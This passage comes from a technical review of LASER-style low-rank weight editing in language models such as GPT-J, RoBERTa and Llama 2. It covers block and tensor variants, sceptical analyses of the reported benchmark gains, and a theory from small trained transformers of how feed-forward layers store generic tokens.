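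$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\\1&-1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

Both singular values are 2, so an ordinary reduction to rank one discards one of two equally strong components. If we cut the matrix in the middle, each half has rank one, so keeping one component per half preserves the whole matrix, which still has rank two. In general, $K$ blocks of rank $j$ can form a matrix of rank up to $Kj$, so a blocked edit may keep more of the original than an unblocked edit with the same nominal rank.

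The example also depends on the order of the rows, since the same cut would gain nothing if they alternated. In a trained layer, the order of neurons is arbitrary, because swapping two neurons along with all their weights leaves the layer's output unchanged. Neighbouring rows therefore have no particular reason to belong together. Sreeram and colleagues use consecutive rows because finding the best groups is computationally intractable. When they added an approximate clustering method to the search on RoBERTa, the result changed for only one dataset, FEVER, where accuracy rose from 52.7% to 53.5%. The benefit of blocks may come mostly from having more edits to choose from.

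### Results on GPT-J and RoBERTa

Sreeram and colleagues used LASER's eight datasets and again reserved 80% of each for the final test. The table gives the average gain over the unedited model in percentage points, and the speed relative to LASER's search.

| Method | GPT-J gain | GPT-J speed | RoBERTa gain | RoBERTa speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LASER | 8.24 | 1 | 3.31 | 1 |
| LASER, choosing on 100 examples | 10.4 | 29 | not reported | not reported |
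| Gradient ranking, single SVD | 5.65 | 10 | not reported | not reported |
| Row blocks, full search | 11.9 | 0.2 | 4.46 | 0.2 |
| Row blocks and gradient ranking | 10.1 | 2 | 3.27 | 0.9 |
| Row blocks and gradient ranking, choosing on 100 examples | 9.19 | 52 | 2.91 | 22 |

On GPT-J, both fast versions with row blocks beat LASER on average, but only because of a jump on the epistemic reasoning dataset. On the other seven datasets, LASER gains 9.2 points on average and the fast versions gain 8.0 and 6.9. On RoBERTa, neither fast version beats LASER, and the more accurate one is also slower than LASER.

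The full search with row blocks beats LASER on all eight GPT-J datasets, though by less than two points on seven of them, and it never does worse than LASER on RoBERTa. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the blocks, because the new search also allowed reductions to 0.5% of the rank, while LASER's grid stopped at 1%. Four of the eight winning edits on GPT-J use the 0.5% setting.

Choosing an edit on 100 examples saves the most time, but it makes small gains hard to detect, since an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 5 points on so few examples. Plain LASER with this shortcut kept nearly all of its large gain on gender (97.2%), but on FEVER it reached only 50.4%, barely above the unedited model. On TruthfulQA, the fastest version with row blocks left GPT-J unedited. For the gradient ranking, 100 examples may be close to the minimum. With 80, the best matrix for gender fell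 from the top five to sixth place, and accuracy dropped from 88.4% to 80.5%.

Sreeram and colleagues argue that a small sample is enough because the edit adapts the model to the format of the prompts, which hardly varies within a dataset. If they are right, a higher score does not necessarily mean the model has improved at the underlying task.

The speeds are also estimates. The researchers counted passes through the model, giving backward passes more weight, and left out the time for computing SVDs. By this count, LASER needs about 6.7 million passes for GPT-J on CounterFact, and the fastest row-block version needs 72,000, of which 53,000 are used only to score the final model. The estimated speedup depends on the size of the dataset, ranging from 93 times on CounterFact to 10 times on epistemic reasoning.

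The new searches also weaken the case that the useful edits to GPT-J are in late layers. On FEVER, LASER's edit to layer 24 scored 56.2%. The full search with row blocks led to an edit at layer 10 that scored 57.8%, and a faster version led to one at layer 6 that scored 56.0%. Edits at quite different depths can therefore give similar gains, so the location of the best edit is weak evidence about where a model stores an unwanted pattern.

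The advantage of editing the input matrix held up better. In a separate comparison on CounterFact, the best edit to an input matrix scored 23.2%, while the best edits to output matrices and to the attention layer's key and query matrices all scored between 13.0% and 13.3%, about the same as the unedited model. Epistemic reasoning showed the same pattern. Each of these comparisons tried only five layers per matrix type and chose the edit using 100 examples.

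### Tensor methods

Luo, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *TRAWL*, simplify several matrices together. For a feed-forward layer, they turn one matrix on its side so that the input and output matrices have the same shape, then stack the two into a three-dimensional array. Their more successful method, called CP decomposition, approximates the array as

$$\mathcal{W} \approx \sum_{r=1}^{R} a_r \circ b_r \circ c_r$$

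where $\circ$ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the next. Each component has a pair of directions, $a_r$ and $b_r$, which both matrices share, while $c_r$ gives the component a separate strength in each matrix. An SVD would let each matrix have its own directions. The second method, Tucker decomposition, also shares directions but allows them to combine in more ways.

The tests used RoBERTa and GPT-J on three of LASER's datasets. The table shows accuracy in percent.

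| Model and dataset | Unedited | LASER | TRAWL, CP | TRAWL, Tucker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, WikidataQA | 28.0 | 30.7 | 43.5 | 41.0 |
| RoBERTa, Bios, profession | 64.5 | 72.5 | 73.1 | 71.5 |
| RoBERTa, HotPotQA | 6.1 | 6.7 | 6.3 | 6.6 |
| GPT-J, WikidataQA | 51.8 | 65.9 | 68.1 | 66.3 |
| GPT-J, Bios, profession | 75.6 | 82.1 | 82.4 | 79.6 |
| GPT-J, HotPotQA | 19.6 | 19.5 | 20.0 | 19.7 |

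Both versions of TRAWL score lower than LASER for RoBERTa on HotPotQA, although Luo and colleagues write that TRAWL consistently outperforms LASER. TRAWL's result is much better than LASER's only for RoBERTa on WikidataQA, and there TRAWL raised the loss slightly, from 9.07 to 9.25, while LASER lowered it to 7.69. The researchers tried many ranks and layers and mention no validation set in their account of the experiments, so some of TRAWL's advantage could come from picking the best of many test scores.

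They also decomposed all of GPT-J's feed-forward layers together, which sharply reduced accuracy on WikidataQA. In RoBERTa, they decomposed one third of the feed-forward layers at a time. WikidataQA accuracy fell to 0.2% when they decomposed the first third and to 4.2% with the middle third, but rose to 31.5% with the last. Decomposing the last third still lowered accuracy on predicting professions by about a point. Late feed-forward layers were thus the safest to decompose in RoBERTa, although most of LASER's best single-matrix edits to the same model were in its first half.

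The second tensor method, TLASER, comes from *Low-Rank Tensor Approximation of Weights in Large Language Models* (January 2026) and works on a single matrix. For GPT-J's input matrix, it cuts the 16,384 rows into four blocks and stacks them into a tensor. A discrete cosine transform then replaces the four blocks with four weighted combinations of them. TLASER reduces the rank of each combination with an SVD and reverses the transform. Sreeram and colleagues also split matrices into blocks of rows, but TLASER mixes the blocks before reducing their rank, so it can use patterns the blocks share.

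*Low-Rank Tensor Approximation of Weights in Large Language Models* tests TLASER only on GPT-J, with 500 TruthfulQA items, at layer 27, keeping 70% of the rank. Editing either the input or the output matrix alone gave 56.4% with TLASER and 56.0% with ordinary LASER. When both matrices were edited, LASER was ahead by the same 0.4 points, which is two answers out of 500. The paper describes these results as "directional trends". The only score it gives for the unedited model, 54.9%, comes from the original LASER paper and a larger set of items, so the experiment doesn't show whether either method improved accuracy.

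TLASER did reproduce the original weights more closely, with an error of 0.13 to 0.14, less than half of LASER's, but it used more numbers to do so. If each of the four combinations keeps 70% of its rank, storing their components takes about 94 million numbers, compared with 59 million for LASER and 67 million for the original matrix.

### Replications and newer models

The clearest independent test of LASER is *Extending Applications of Layer Selecting Rank Reduction*, a 2024 Stanford student project by Alappat. Alappat fine-tuned BERT on three tasks, then tried about 50 edits to its last six layers. The best edit for classifying the sentiment of film reviews raised accuracy from 50.8% to 51.3%, or about six more correct sentences out of 1,105. The best edit for recognising paraphrases raised accuracy from 84.2% to 84.6% but lowered accuracy on sentiment. For sentence similarity, the correlation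 with human ratings rose from 0.705 to 0.709. Alappat picked the best of many edits using the same examples that produced these scores, so the gains could easily be chance. Combining several edits did no better than the best single ones. The weak result fits Staats and colleagues' suggestion that fine-tuning stores useful information in small components, but LASER might help little anyway on a task where BERT doesn't make errors like answering "the".

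Other tests of removing small components have given conflicting results, although they weren't attempts to replicate LASER. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) reviews several. Joshi and colleagues (2025) found that task accuracy was largely unchanged after removing the smallest 5 to 15% of singular values. Hsu and colleagues (2022) found that, in BERT fine-tuned on sentence similarity, removing the smallest tenth in each layer did as much damage as removing the second-largest tenth.

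Rank reduction is common on newer models, but it is used for compression, which accepts some loss of accuracy to save memory. *Advancing SVD-based LLM Compression via Layer-Wise Error Model Search* (2026) covers Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1 70B. When its method shrinks the Llama model to 80% of its parameters, average accuracy is 4.0 points higher than with uniform compression. This compares two compressed models, so it doesn't show an improvement over the original. *GRASP* (2025) also uses gradients to choose which SVD components to keep, and retains 90% of the original performance after 20% compression.

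*Low-Rank Compression of Language Models via Differentiable Rank Selection* (2025) uses an optimiser to choose which components of each matrix to keep. The method compressed early layers and the key and query matrices most, and left the feed-forward layers largely intact. When Llama 2 7B was compressed to 80% of its parameters, choosing components freely gave better accuracy on every dataset tested than keeping the largest ones. Size is therefore an unreliable guide to a component's usefulness, and LASER may miss better edits by always discarding the smallest components.

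Searches for a LASER-style gain in accuracy have covered BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-J and Llama 2 7B, though among the studies described here only Sharma and colleagues included Llama 2. No one seems to have published such a search on a model released in 2025 or 2026. The compute required is no longer a good reason for this gap, since the fastest row-block search on GPT-J needed only about 19,000 passes over short prompts before the final test. Many recent models raise a new difficulty because they use a mixture-of-experts design, which replaces the feed-forward layer with many smaller networks and sends each token through only a few of them. Editing one matrix in these networks would therefore affect only some of the tokens.

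## How much of the benchmark gain is reasoning

Sreeram and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 24.6 percentage points in their abstract. That figure is the difference between GPT-J's scores on epistemic reasoning with LASER (38.3%) and with row blocks (62.9%). A model could gain nearly as much without reading the questions, by switching from always giving one answer to always giving the other. Several other gains have similarly simple explanations, though the gains on factual recall are harder to dismiss.

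### Always giving the same answer

The epistemic task has only two labels, "entailment" and "non-entailment". In an example from *Beyond Confidence* (2026), the premise is that Isabella recognizes that a crowd is walking about a foggy square at night. The model has to decide whether it follows that she recognizes that a group of people is walking there.

Before editing, RoBERTa and GPT-J both score 37.1%. GPT-J's best score after editing is 62.9%, and the two figures add up to 100%. This would happen if 37.1% of the test items had one label, the unedited models always gave that label, and the edited GPT-J always gave the other. Otherwise, two very different models would both have to score far below chance by the same margin. The single-label explanation is an inference from the scores, because neither Sharma and colleagues nor Sreeram and colleagues report how many items have each label or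 how often the models chose each one.

The dataset's origin fits this reading. Sileo and Lernould note in *MindGames* (2023) that BigBench took it from a 2021 project by Michael Cohen and that it covers "only one shallow aspect" of epistemic reasoning. Cohen generated the items from templates for *Exploring RoBERTa's theory of mind through textual entailment*. For example, "John knows that there is milk" entails that there is milk, but "John thinks that there is milk" does not. Nine of the 16 main templates are labeled "non-entailment", and the share ranges from 53% to 64% depending on which of Cohen's extra templates we include. The mix of templates in BigBench's 2,000 items could differ, so these counts support a "non-entailment" majority but don't confirm the 62.9% figure.

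An unedited model might favour "entailment" because the premise and hypothesis share words, or because the label is shorter than "non-entailment". Cohen tested a larger RoBERTa, fine-tuned on similar questions, and found that it treated "thinks" like "knows". It correctly rejected the step from "John thinks that there is milk" to "there is milk" in only 0.6% of cases. Cohen suggests that it relied on the shared words. A label's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which puts a longer label at a disadvantage. *Selection-Inference* (2022), which uses the same dataset, tests a correction for length, but Sharma and colleagues don't mention one.

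If 62.9% of the items are "non-entailment", Llama 2's rise from 44.8% to 63.4% looks less impressive, because the edited model got only about eight more of the 1,600 test items right than it would have by always giving that label. RoBERTa's rise to 41.8% leaves it far below 62.9%, and even this rise is doubtful, because Sreeram and colleagues list the same edit twice, with a score of 41.8% in one place and 37.2% in another.

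Accuracy is a poor measure when one label is more common, so *TextReasoningBench* (2026) focuses on macro-F1. For each label, F1 combines precision (how often the model is right when it gives the label) with recall (how many of the items with that label it finds). Macro-F1 averages F1 across the labels. When 37.1% of items are "entailment" and 62.9% are "non-entailment", always answering "entailment" gives a macro-F1 of 27%, always answering "non-entailment" gives 39%, and flipping a coin gives about 49%. Sileo and Lernould instead used equal numbers of true and false items in their own dataset.

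### TruthfulQA and FEVER

Several TruthfulQA scores are close to 56.2%. RoBERTa scores 56.2% before and after LASER, and Llama 2 rises from 50.5% to 56.2%. With row blocks, RoBERTa reaches 56.3% and GPT-J 56.1%. Models that nearly always answer "false" would get about these scores if about 56.2% of the items are false.

Most of the items are probably false, because each possible answer to a question became a separate item. *Are Machines Better at Complex Reasoning?* (2024) notes that converting multiple-choice questions in this way produces more negative labels. The LASER paper's example question, about eating watermelon seeds, has five true answers and seven false ones.

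RoBERTa's results support the same explanation. Its loss fell from 1.60 to 1.42, so the edit changed the probabilities, but its accuracy stayed the same. This could happen if "false" remained the more probable label on almost every item. This evidence is also indirect, but without label counts, the TruthfulQA results can't support a claim of better reasoning. TruthfulQA and epistemic reasoning together account for about half of Llama 2's total gain across the eight datasets.

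FEVER is different. The unedited RoBERTa and GPT-J score 50.0% and 50.2%, as a fixed answer would if the labels were balanced. But a fixed answer can produce only two scores, which add up to 100, and different edits to GPT-J scored 53.3%, 56.2% and 57.8%. At most one of these can come from a fixed answer. The gains are still modest. A model that knows a fraction $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest on a balanced test has an expected accuracy of

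$$k + \frac{1-k}{2}$$

so 56.2% is what we would expect from a model that knows about 12% of the answers.

### A preference for one label

GPT-J's largest gain with LASER was on predicting gender, where accuracy rose from 70.9% to 97.5%. This gain could come from removing a preference for one label, which a model can have without always choosing that label.

To see how, let $s = \ln p(\text{female}) - \ln p(\text{male})$, so the model answers "female" when $s$ is positive. Suppose there are equal numbers of men and women, and $s$ is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 2 for women and −2 for men. The model is then right 97.7% of the time. Subtracting 2.2 from every $s$ gives the model a general preference for "male". It still gets almost all the men right, but it misclassifies 58% of the women, and accuracy falls to 71%.

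These numbers are invented, but they are close to GPT-J's scores before and after the edit. Removing a fixed preference could therefore produce the entire gain without making the model any better at telling the biographies apart. The task also needs little reasoning, since a pronoun or a first name is often enough. The sample biography in the LASER paper, for example, begins with "Nancy Lee". Removing a preference could also explain the improvement on FEVER, if GPT-J's probabilities already differed slightly between true and false claims but a preference for one label hid the difference.

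An easy control would be to leave the weights alone and add a constant to one label's log-probability, choosing the constant on the validation set. If that raised accuracy as much as the edit did, there would be no reason to think the edit did more than correct a bias toward one label. Neither group reports this comparison.

### Answer format and prompting

The scoring rule is a more likely explanation for the gains on CounterFact. Answers there are open-ended, so a fixed answer or a preference between two labels can't explain the gains. Chen and colleagues found that Pythia-1B, an open model, continued "Madrid is located in" with "the north of Spain" before the edit and with "Spain" after it. Under the one-token rule used for GPT-J, only the second answer would count as correct. Under the ten-token rule used for Llama 2, both would, even though Madrid is not in the north of Spain.

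On CounterFact, GPT-J gained 10.9 points under the one-token rule, while Llama 2 gained only 2.0 under the ten-token rule. This fits the format explanation, but the two models also differ in other ways. The WikidataQA result is evidence against the simplest version of that explanation, because GPT-J could generate up to ten tokens there and still gained 14.1 points from the same edit that worked best on CounterFact. Format could still matter if starting with "the" led the model into a phrase that never reached the expected answer. Scoring the same outputs after one, five, ten and twenty tokens would show how much of the gain depends on the cutoff.

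Some CounterFact prompts barely indicate what kind of answer is expected. Sreeram and colleagues quote one that begins with an unrelated sentence about a footballer and ends "The Tracy Morgan show was released on". The expected answer is "NBC", although most readers would probably continue with a date. An edit could raise the score on such prompts just by adapting the model to the format, and Sreeram and colleagues believe this is what happens.

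If format is the problem, a clearer prompt might solve it. Chen and colleagues note that Pythia-1B predicts "Spain" without any edit when the prompt is "Madrid is located in the country of". They add that a longer prompt takes more computation to process. On school mathematics problems, they found that LASER helped with one or two worked examples in the prompt but hurt with four or eight.

Researchers can also use labelled examples to search for a prompt, much as LASER uses them to search for an edit. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022), a language model generated candidate instructions, and the researchers kept the one that gave the highest accuracy. With the chosen instructions, InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, matched or beat its score with the default human prompt on 17 of 21 BigBench tasks. A fair test of LASER would compare it with a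 prompt search that used the same validation examples, but neither Sharma and colleagues nor Sreeram and colleagues report this comparison. A good prompt and a good edit might also fix different errors, in which case using both would work better than either alone.

### Choosing the best of 504 edits

Trying many edits also creates an opportunity for luck. Sreeram and colleagues count 28 layers, 2 matrices and 9 levels of reduction for GPT-J, which makes 504 edits. On epistemic reasoning, the search scores each edit on 400 validation examples. For a true accuracy of 37.1%, the standard error is

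$$\sqrt{\frac{0.371 \times 0.629}{400}} \approx 0.024$$

or 2.4 percentage points. Suppose that no edit had any effect on the true accuracy and that the errors in the 504 scores were independent. The best of 504 normally distributed scores is on average about 3 standard errors above the mean, so the winning edit would score about 44% on the validation set through luck alone. With only 100 validation examples, it would score about 52%.

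The actual effect of luck is smaller, because every edit is tested on the same questions and many edits change few answers. If two equally accurate edits differ in correctness on 5% of the questions, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy on 400 examples is 1.1 points. CounterFact has about 13,000 validation examples, so even if errors were independent, luck would give the best-scoring edit an advantage of only 0.9 points.

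The search never uses the 1,600 test examples, so this luck doesn't inflate the reported gain. In the example where no edit has any effect, the winner would score 44% on validation but only 37.1% on average on the test set. Noisy selection does tend to miss better edits. The test set also doesn't guard against fixed answers. If "non-entailment" is the more common label in both sets, an edit that makes the model always answer "non-entailment" will do well on both.

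The validation split may also be a problem. Sreeram and colleagues had the search choose among the same five matrices using either all 400 validation examples or a random 100 of them. The edit chosen with all 400 scored 38.3% on the test set, while the one chosen with 100 scored 62.9%. They suggest that the dataset is small and noisy, and that its first 20%, which serves as the validation set, can lead the search to a poor edit.

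Sampling noise is unlikely to explain so large a reversal. If each edit in effect makes the model always give the same answer, the better edit should lead by about 25 points on a random sample of 400, with a standard error of 4.8. Losing that lead by chance would take a deviation of about five standard errors. It seems more likely that the first 400 examples have nearly equal numbers of each label. Both edits would then score about 50% on validation, and the choice between them would depend on a handful of examples. This would also explain how the row-block search, which used the same 400 examples, ended up at 62.9%. Label counts for the two parts of the dataset would show whether this explanation is right, and shuffling the examples before splitting them would avoid the problem.

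### The gains that remain

The table shows how well each alternative explanation fits the gains. "Chance" refers to sampling error on the test set.

| Dataset | Fixed answer | Format or label preference | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | ruled out | likely for part of GPT-J's gain | ruled out |
| WikidataQA | ruled out | possible, but not through the one-token rule | unlikely |
| HotPotQA | ruled out | possible | possible, since no gain exceeds 0.7 points |
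| FEVER | ruled out for most edits | possible | unlikely |
| Bios, gender | very unlikely | likely | ruled out |
| Bios, profession | very unlikely | possible | unlikely |
| TruthfulQA | likely | possible | possible for GPT-J, unlikely for Llama 2 |
| Epistemic reasoning | likely | possible | possible for GPT-J's 1.2 points with LASER |

CounterFact is the best evidence against the sceptical explanations. Its test set has about 52,600 prompts, with three wordings of each fact. GPT-J gains 10.9 points on it, and the standard error would be only about 0.3 points even if the model always got all three wordings of a fact right or all three wrong. The gain also grows steadily as the reductions become more severe, whereas a lucky choice among hundreds of edits would more likely produce an isolated peak.

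This gain still has value under the format explanation, because lowering the score of "the" could reveal so many right answers only if GPT-J had already stored them.

That is evidence of better access to single facts, but it is little evidence of better multi-step reasoning. Of the datasets, HotPotQA comes closest to testing multi-step reasoning because its questions require combining facts, and LASER's average gain is smallest there.

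## A small transformer trained to show the division of labour

Nobody controlled what GPT-J learned from the Pile, so its CounterFact scores are weak evidence about which of its layers stores "the". In work presented at ICLR in 2025, Chen and colleagues instead trained small transformers on artificial sequences, where they knew exactly which predictions needed the context.

### The noisy recall task

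The sequences use 65 ordinary characters and one extra token, the noise token, which stands in for a generic word and appears below as #. One character, written Q here, is the trigger in every sequence. The researchers build a sequence like this:

1. Pick one of the 65 characters at random as the answer.
2. Add characters one at a time, following the letter statistics of a small collection of Shakespeare's text.
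3. After every Q, add # with probability $\alpha$ and the answer otherwise.
4. End the sequence with Q. The model has to predict the next token, which follows the same rule as after any other Q.

If the answer is m, a short sequence might be:

t h e Q m a n d Q # o u r Q m i s Q

The next token is either m or the noise token #. In another sequence the answer could be k instead of m, so the model can find it only by checking what followed Q earlier. The noise token never changes, so predicting it requires no context, just as "the" is a reasonable guess after "in". *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) had used a similar task without the noise token.

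The model has two blocks, each with an attention layer and a ReLU feed-forward layer. Its vectors have 256 dimensions, and each sequence has 256 tokens. Chen and colleagues set $\alpha = 0.5$ for training, so the best possible prediction gives # and the answer a probability of 50% each. They trained on batches of 512 sequences, scored only the prediction after the last Q, and left the token vectors and the final matrix at their random starting values.

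Attention can find the answer without the feed-forward layers, through a mechanism called an induction head, which *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes. The first attention layer adds to each token's vector a record of the token before it, so the vector for m also contains Q. At the final Q, the second attention layer finds a vector with that record and copies its token. The paper left out the feed-forward layers for a similar task without noise, as "neither necessary nor useful".

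### Removing a feed-forward layer

After training, the full model gives # a probability of about 0.5, as it should. Chen and colleagues then reduced the rank of the input matrix in the second feed-forward layer. Removing the layer completely worked best, raising the probability of the correct character to about 0.98. They conclude that this layer stores the association between Q and #.

The edit counts as an improvement only because the test never accepts # as an answer. On sequences like those in training, the edited model would do much worse. The lowest possible loss there is that of a coin flip, $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. A model that gives the answer 98% leaves at most 2% for #, so its loss is at least

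$$\tfrac12(-\ln 0.98) + \tfrac12(-\ln 0.02) \approx 1.97$$

As in the Madrid example, the edit only removes support for a competing token, here one that was right half the time in training.

Which layer to remove depends on the model's design. Chen and colleagues also tried versions in which one feed-forward layer is linear, meaning a single matrix with no ReLU.

| First feed-forward layer | Second feed-forward layer | Effect of removing the first | Effect of removing the second |
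|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | ReLU | mostly predicts # | mostly correct |
| ReLU | linear | more correct, with the lower loss | more correct |
| linear | ReLU | predicts # more often | more correct |

The noise association is therefore not always in the last layer. Even in a two-block model, a small design change can shift the best place to edit.

Results were similar on a harder task, where Q appears three times before the end, followed twice by the same wrong character and once by the answer. The model has to pick the character that follows Q only once. Removing the last feed-forward layer improved accuracy in all the trained models, which had three to seven layers.

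### The order of learning

The model learns the noise token, #, first. Within about five training steps it predicts # almost every time, and the share then falls to about half as the model learns to find the answer. If the researchers counted only the model's top choice, we would expect the early peak even if the model were not overconfident. Until the model can find the answer, the best it can do is give # a probability of 50% and each of the 65 characters less than 1%, so # is always the top choice.

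The model in earlier work by Bietti and colleagues learned in the same order, acquiring general bigrams quickly and the induction head more slowly. The order also doesn't depend on training from scratch. When Chen and colleagues first trained a model without noise and then introduced #, the model again switched to predicting # within a few steps.

The second attention layer also changes in that experiment. After training without noise, it gives weight to every token that follows Q, including # when it first appears. After further training with noise, it gives weight only to the answers and skips #. A constant contribution from a feed-forward layer fits the data better than having attention copy both # and the answer. The true probability of # is always 0.5, but with copying, the predicted probability would depend on how often # happened to follow Q in that sequence.

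### Theorem 1: the first training step

Chen and colleagues analyse a simpler model to explain why the feed-forward layer learns the noise first. It has one attention layer and one linear feed-forward layer, and its logits are the sum of the two layers' contributions. The feed-forward layer receives only the vector at the last position, which represents the final Q and the token before it. All the trained weights start at zero, the token vectors are at right angles to each other, and the 65 ordinary characters are equally common outside the trigger rule.

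Theorem 1 is about the margin $\Delta$, the logit of # minus the highest logit of any other token. After one training step on $m$ sequences, the two layers contribute approximately

$$\Delta_{ff} \approx \eta_f\,\alpha, \qquad \Delta_{attn} \approx \eta_v\,\frac{\alpha}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of ordinary characters, and $\eta_f$ and $\eta_v$ are the learning rates, which set the size of the step for each layer. With $\alpha = 0.5$, $N = 65$ and both learning rates equal to 1, the feed-forward margin is 0.5 and the attention margin about 0.008.

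The derivation of the feed-forward result starts with all 66 tokens at probability $1/66$. A training step changes each token's logit in proportion to how often the token is correct minus the probability the model assigns it. For #, that is $0.5 - 1/66 \approx 0.485$. Each ordinary character is correct in only $0.5/65$ of sequences, so its logit changes by $0.5/65 - 1/66 \approx -0.007$. The margin is therefore about 0.49. Every training sequence ends with Q, so every example contributes to the same update, which applies in full to any test sequence.

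Attention spreads the same signal over many characters. When its weights are zero, it gives every position equal weight and outputs the average of the token vectors in the sequence, so each of the $N$ characters makes up about $1/N$ of that average. The update links # to the average from the training sequences, and its effect on a new sequence depends on how much that average overlaps with the new sequence's average. The overlap is a sum of $N$ products, each about $1/N \times 1/N$, so it is about $1/N$.

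### How much gradient noise explains

Chen and colleagues point to noise in the gradients as a key reason for the division of labour. This noise has nothing to do with the token #. It is the random variation in an update that comes from training on a limited number of sequences. The full theorem puts limits on it:

$$|\Delta_{ff} - \eta_f\alpha| \le \eta_f\, O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{L}{m}}\right), \qquad \left|\Delta_{attn} - \frac{\eta_v\hat\alpha}{N}\right| \le \eta_v\, O\!\left(\sqrt{\Big(\frac{1}{TN}+\frac{1}{N^2}\Big)\frac{L}{m}} + \frac{L}{m}\right)$$

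Here $T$ is the sequence length, $L$ grows only logarithmically with $N$, and $\hat\alpha$ is nearly equal to $\alpha$ when # is rare. $O$ means "up to a constant factor". The feed-forward margin is reliable once $m$ is moderately larger than $L$. For attention, the last term, $L/m$, must be smaller than the signal, $\alpha/N$, which requires on the order of $N$ sequences, ignoring logarithms. With that many sequences, attention could also learn the noise token in one step if its learning rate were about $N$ times larger.

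However, these are upper limits on the error, so they don't prove that attention would fail with fewer sequences. The last term allows for extreme cases, such as a sequence that repeats one character almost throughout. Without that term, the remaining error would be small compared with the signal after only a few multiples of $L$ sequences, as long as $T$ is at least as large as $N$. The experiments also used 512 sequences per step, about eight times $N$. The theorem is therefore stronger evidence that attention has a smaller signal than that it has a noisier one.

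The distinction matters because the optimiser can compensate for a small signal. Adam, which adjusts each weight's step to the recent size of its gradient, could cancel much of the factor of $N$. The main experiments used plain gradient descent, which makes no such adjustment. Chen and colleagues also tried Adam on the harder task with three occurrences of Q. Keeping 1% of the rank of the last input matrix still helped in models with three and four layers, but the five-layer model failed to train. So the effect can also occur with Adam, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

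Learning the noise token first can be enough to keep it out of the other layer. In an approximate account of the later steps, the push towards # is proportional to $\alpha - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model currently gives it. The feed-forward layer raises the logit of # until $p$ reaches $\alpha$. If the other logits are still near zero, this happens at

$$\ln N + \ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

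or about 4.2 in the example. At that point the average push is zero for every layer, so attention has no remaining error from which to learn the noise token.

### Theorem 2: how attention avoids the noise

Theorem 2 starts from this point, assuming unlimited data and a feed-forward layer that already gives # the right probability. Attention has to learn the value matrix, which determines what it copies from a position, and the query-key matrix, which determines how much weight each position gets.

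The value matrix first learns to copy ordinary characters, so that m in the context raises the logit of m. It doesn't get the same training for #, because the feed-forward layer has already learned to predict #. Attending to the answer then reduces the loss more than attending to #. The theorem shows that the next training step changes the query-key matrix to shift attention towards positions after Q and, among those, towards ordinary characters rather than #.

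The predicted differences are tiny. The preference for positions after Q is at least on the order of $1/N^3$, and the preference for the answer over # is at least on the order of $1/N^4$. For $N = 65$, these bounds are about $4 \times 10^{-6}$ and $6 \times 10^{-8}$, times unknown constants. The theorem therefore shows which way attention starts to move, and the evidence for the final pattern comes from the experiment.

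The proof doesn't quite cover the experiment, because it requires $\alpha$ to be at most 0.38 and the experiment used 0.5. An appendix describes how attention could start avoiding # even earlier, but the argument assumes # is rarer in the sequences than the other characters. Chen and colleagues note that it would give the opposite result if # were more common. This is a serious limitation for a theory of words like "the", which are generic largely because they are so common.

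### Theorem 3: a model without feed-forward layers

If the model has no feed-forward layers, attention has to store both the noise token and the copying rule. Chen and colleagues trained a two-layer model of this kind and found that reducing the rank of part of the first attention layer's value matrix helped a little. The best setting kept 5% of the rank, or 12 components, while keeping only 1%, or two components, ruined the model.

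Theorem 3 explains how rank reduction could help, using a single matrix with only two ordinary tokens, A and B. The matrix receives the correct answer and has to predict it with probability $1-\alpha$ and # otherwise. Trained from zero, it always has the same two components. Here is an invented example for $\alpha = 0.3$, with a column for each input and rows for A, B and #:

$$W = 3\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + 0.72\begin{pmatrix}-1&-1\\-1&-1\\2&2\end{pmatrix}$$

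The first component distinguishes A from B and has singular value 6. The second raises # for both inputs and has singular value 2.5. For input A, the full matrix gives A a probability of about 70% and # about 30%. Removing the second component changes these to 95% and 5%. Chen and colleagues prove that, for $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 0.4, the reduced matrix's probability for # falls towards zero as training continues, even though the full matrix still gives # probability $\alpha$.

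They also ran a version with three ordinary tokens, $\alpha = 0.03$ and random token vectors, repeating it 20 times. Dropping the weakest of the three components usually reduced the loss on noise-free data to well below the full matrix's loss of about 0.03.

"Smallest" doesn't mean "small" here. In the two-token case, the noise component ends up with about 58% of the strength of the other one. With more tokens, it doesn't even stay the smallest. By symmetry, each input has a weight $x$ to itself, $y$ to every other ordinary token and $z$ to #, and training from zero keeps $x + (N-1)y + z = 0$. The noise component then has singular value $|z|\sqrt{N+1}$, while the components that distinguish the tokens each have $x - y$. As training continues, $x$ and $z$ grow together, and the ratio of noise to the others approaches

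$$\frac{N-1}{\sqrt{N+1}}$$

This ratio is 0.58 for two tokens, 1 for three and 7.9 for 65. With four or more tokens, the noise component eventually becomes the largest, and rank reduction would remove it last. Chen and colleagues write that the proof is easy to extend to more tokens, but only the result that the noise has its own component extends. They acknowledge in an appendix that with many tokens this component may not be the smallest, and that removing it would then take a more careful edit. A trained transformer is more complicated than this matrix, so we can't infer much about GPT-J from the ratio. But it does mean that Theorem 3 can't explain in general why LASER helps by discarding small components.

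### How much of the result is built into the task

In the simplified model, the feed-forward layer receives only the last Q and the token before it, so it cannot find the answer from earlier in the sequence. It can learn the association with #, which depends only on the last token. The design therefore prevents the feed-forward layer from learning in-context reasoning. The theorems are still informative, because attention could also have learned the noise token.

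The two-layer experiment is a fairer test because its second feed-forward layer receives the output of attention and could have helped copy the answer. However, the researchers scored only predictions after Q, so the layer never had to distinguish Q from anything else. When they fed it other characters directly, it gave # a high logit for all of them. The layer therefore learned something simpler than a bigram, closer to a constant preference for #. A version with five trigger characters doesn't change this, because # can still follow all of them.

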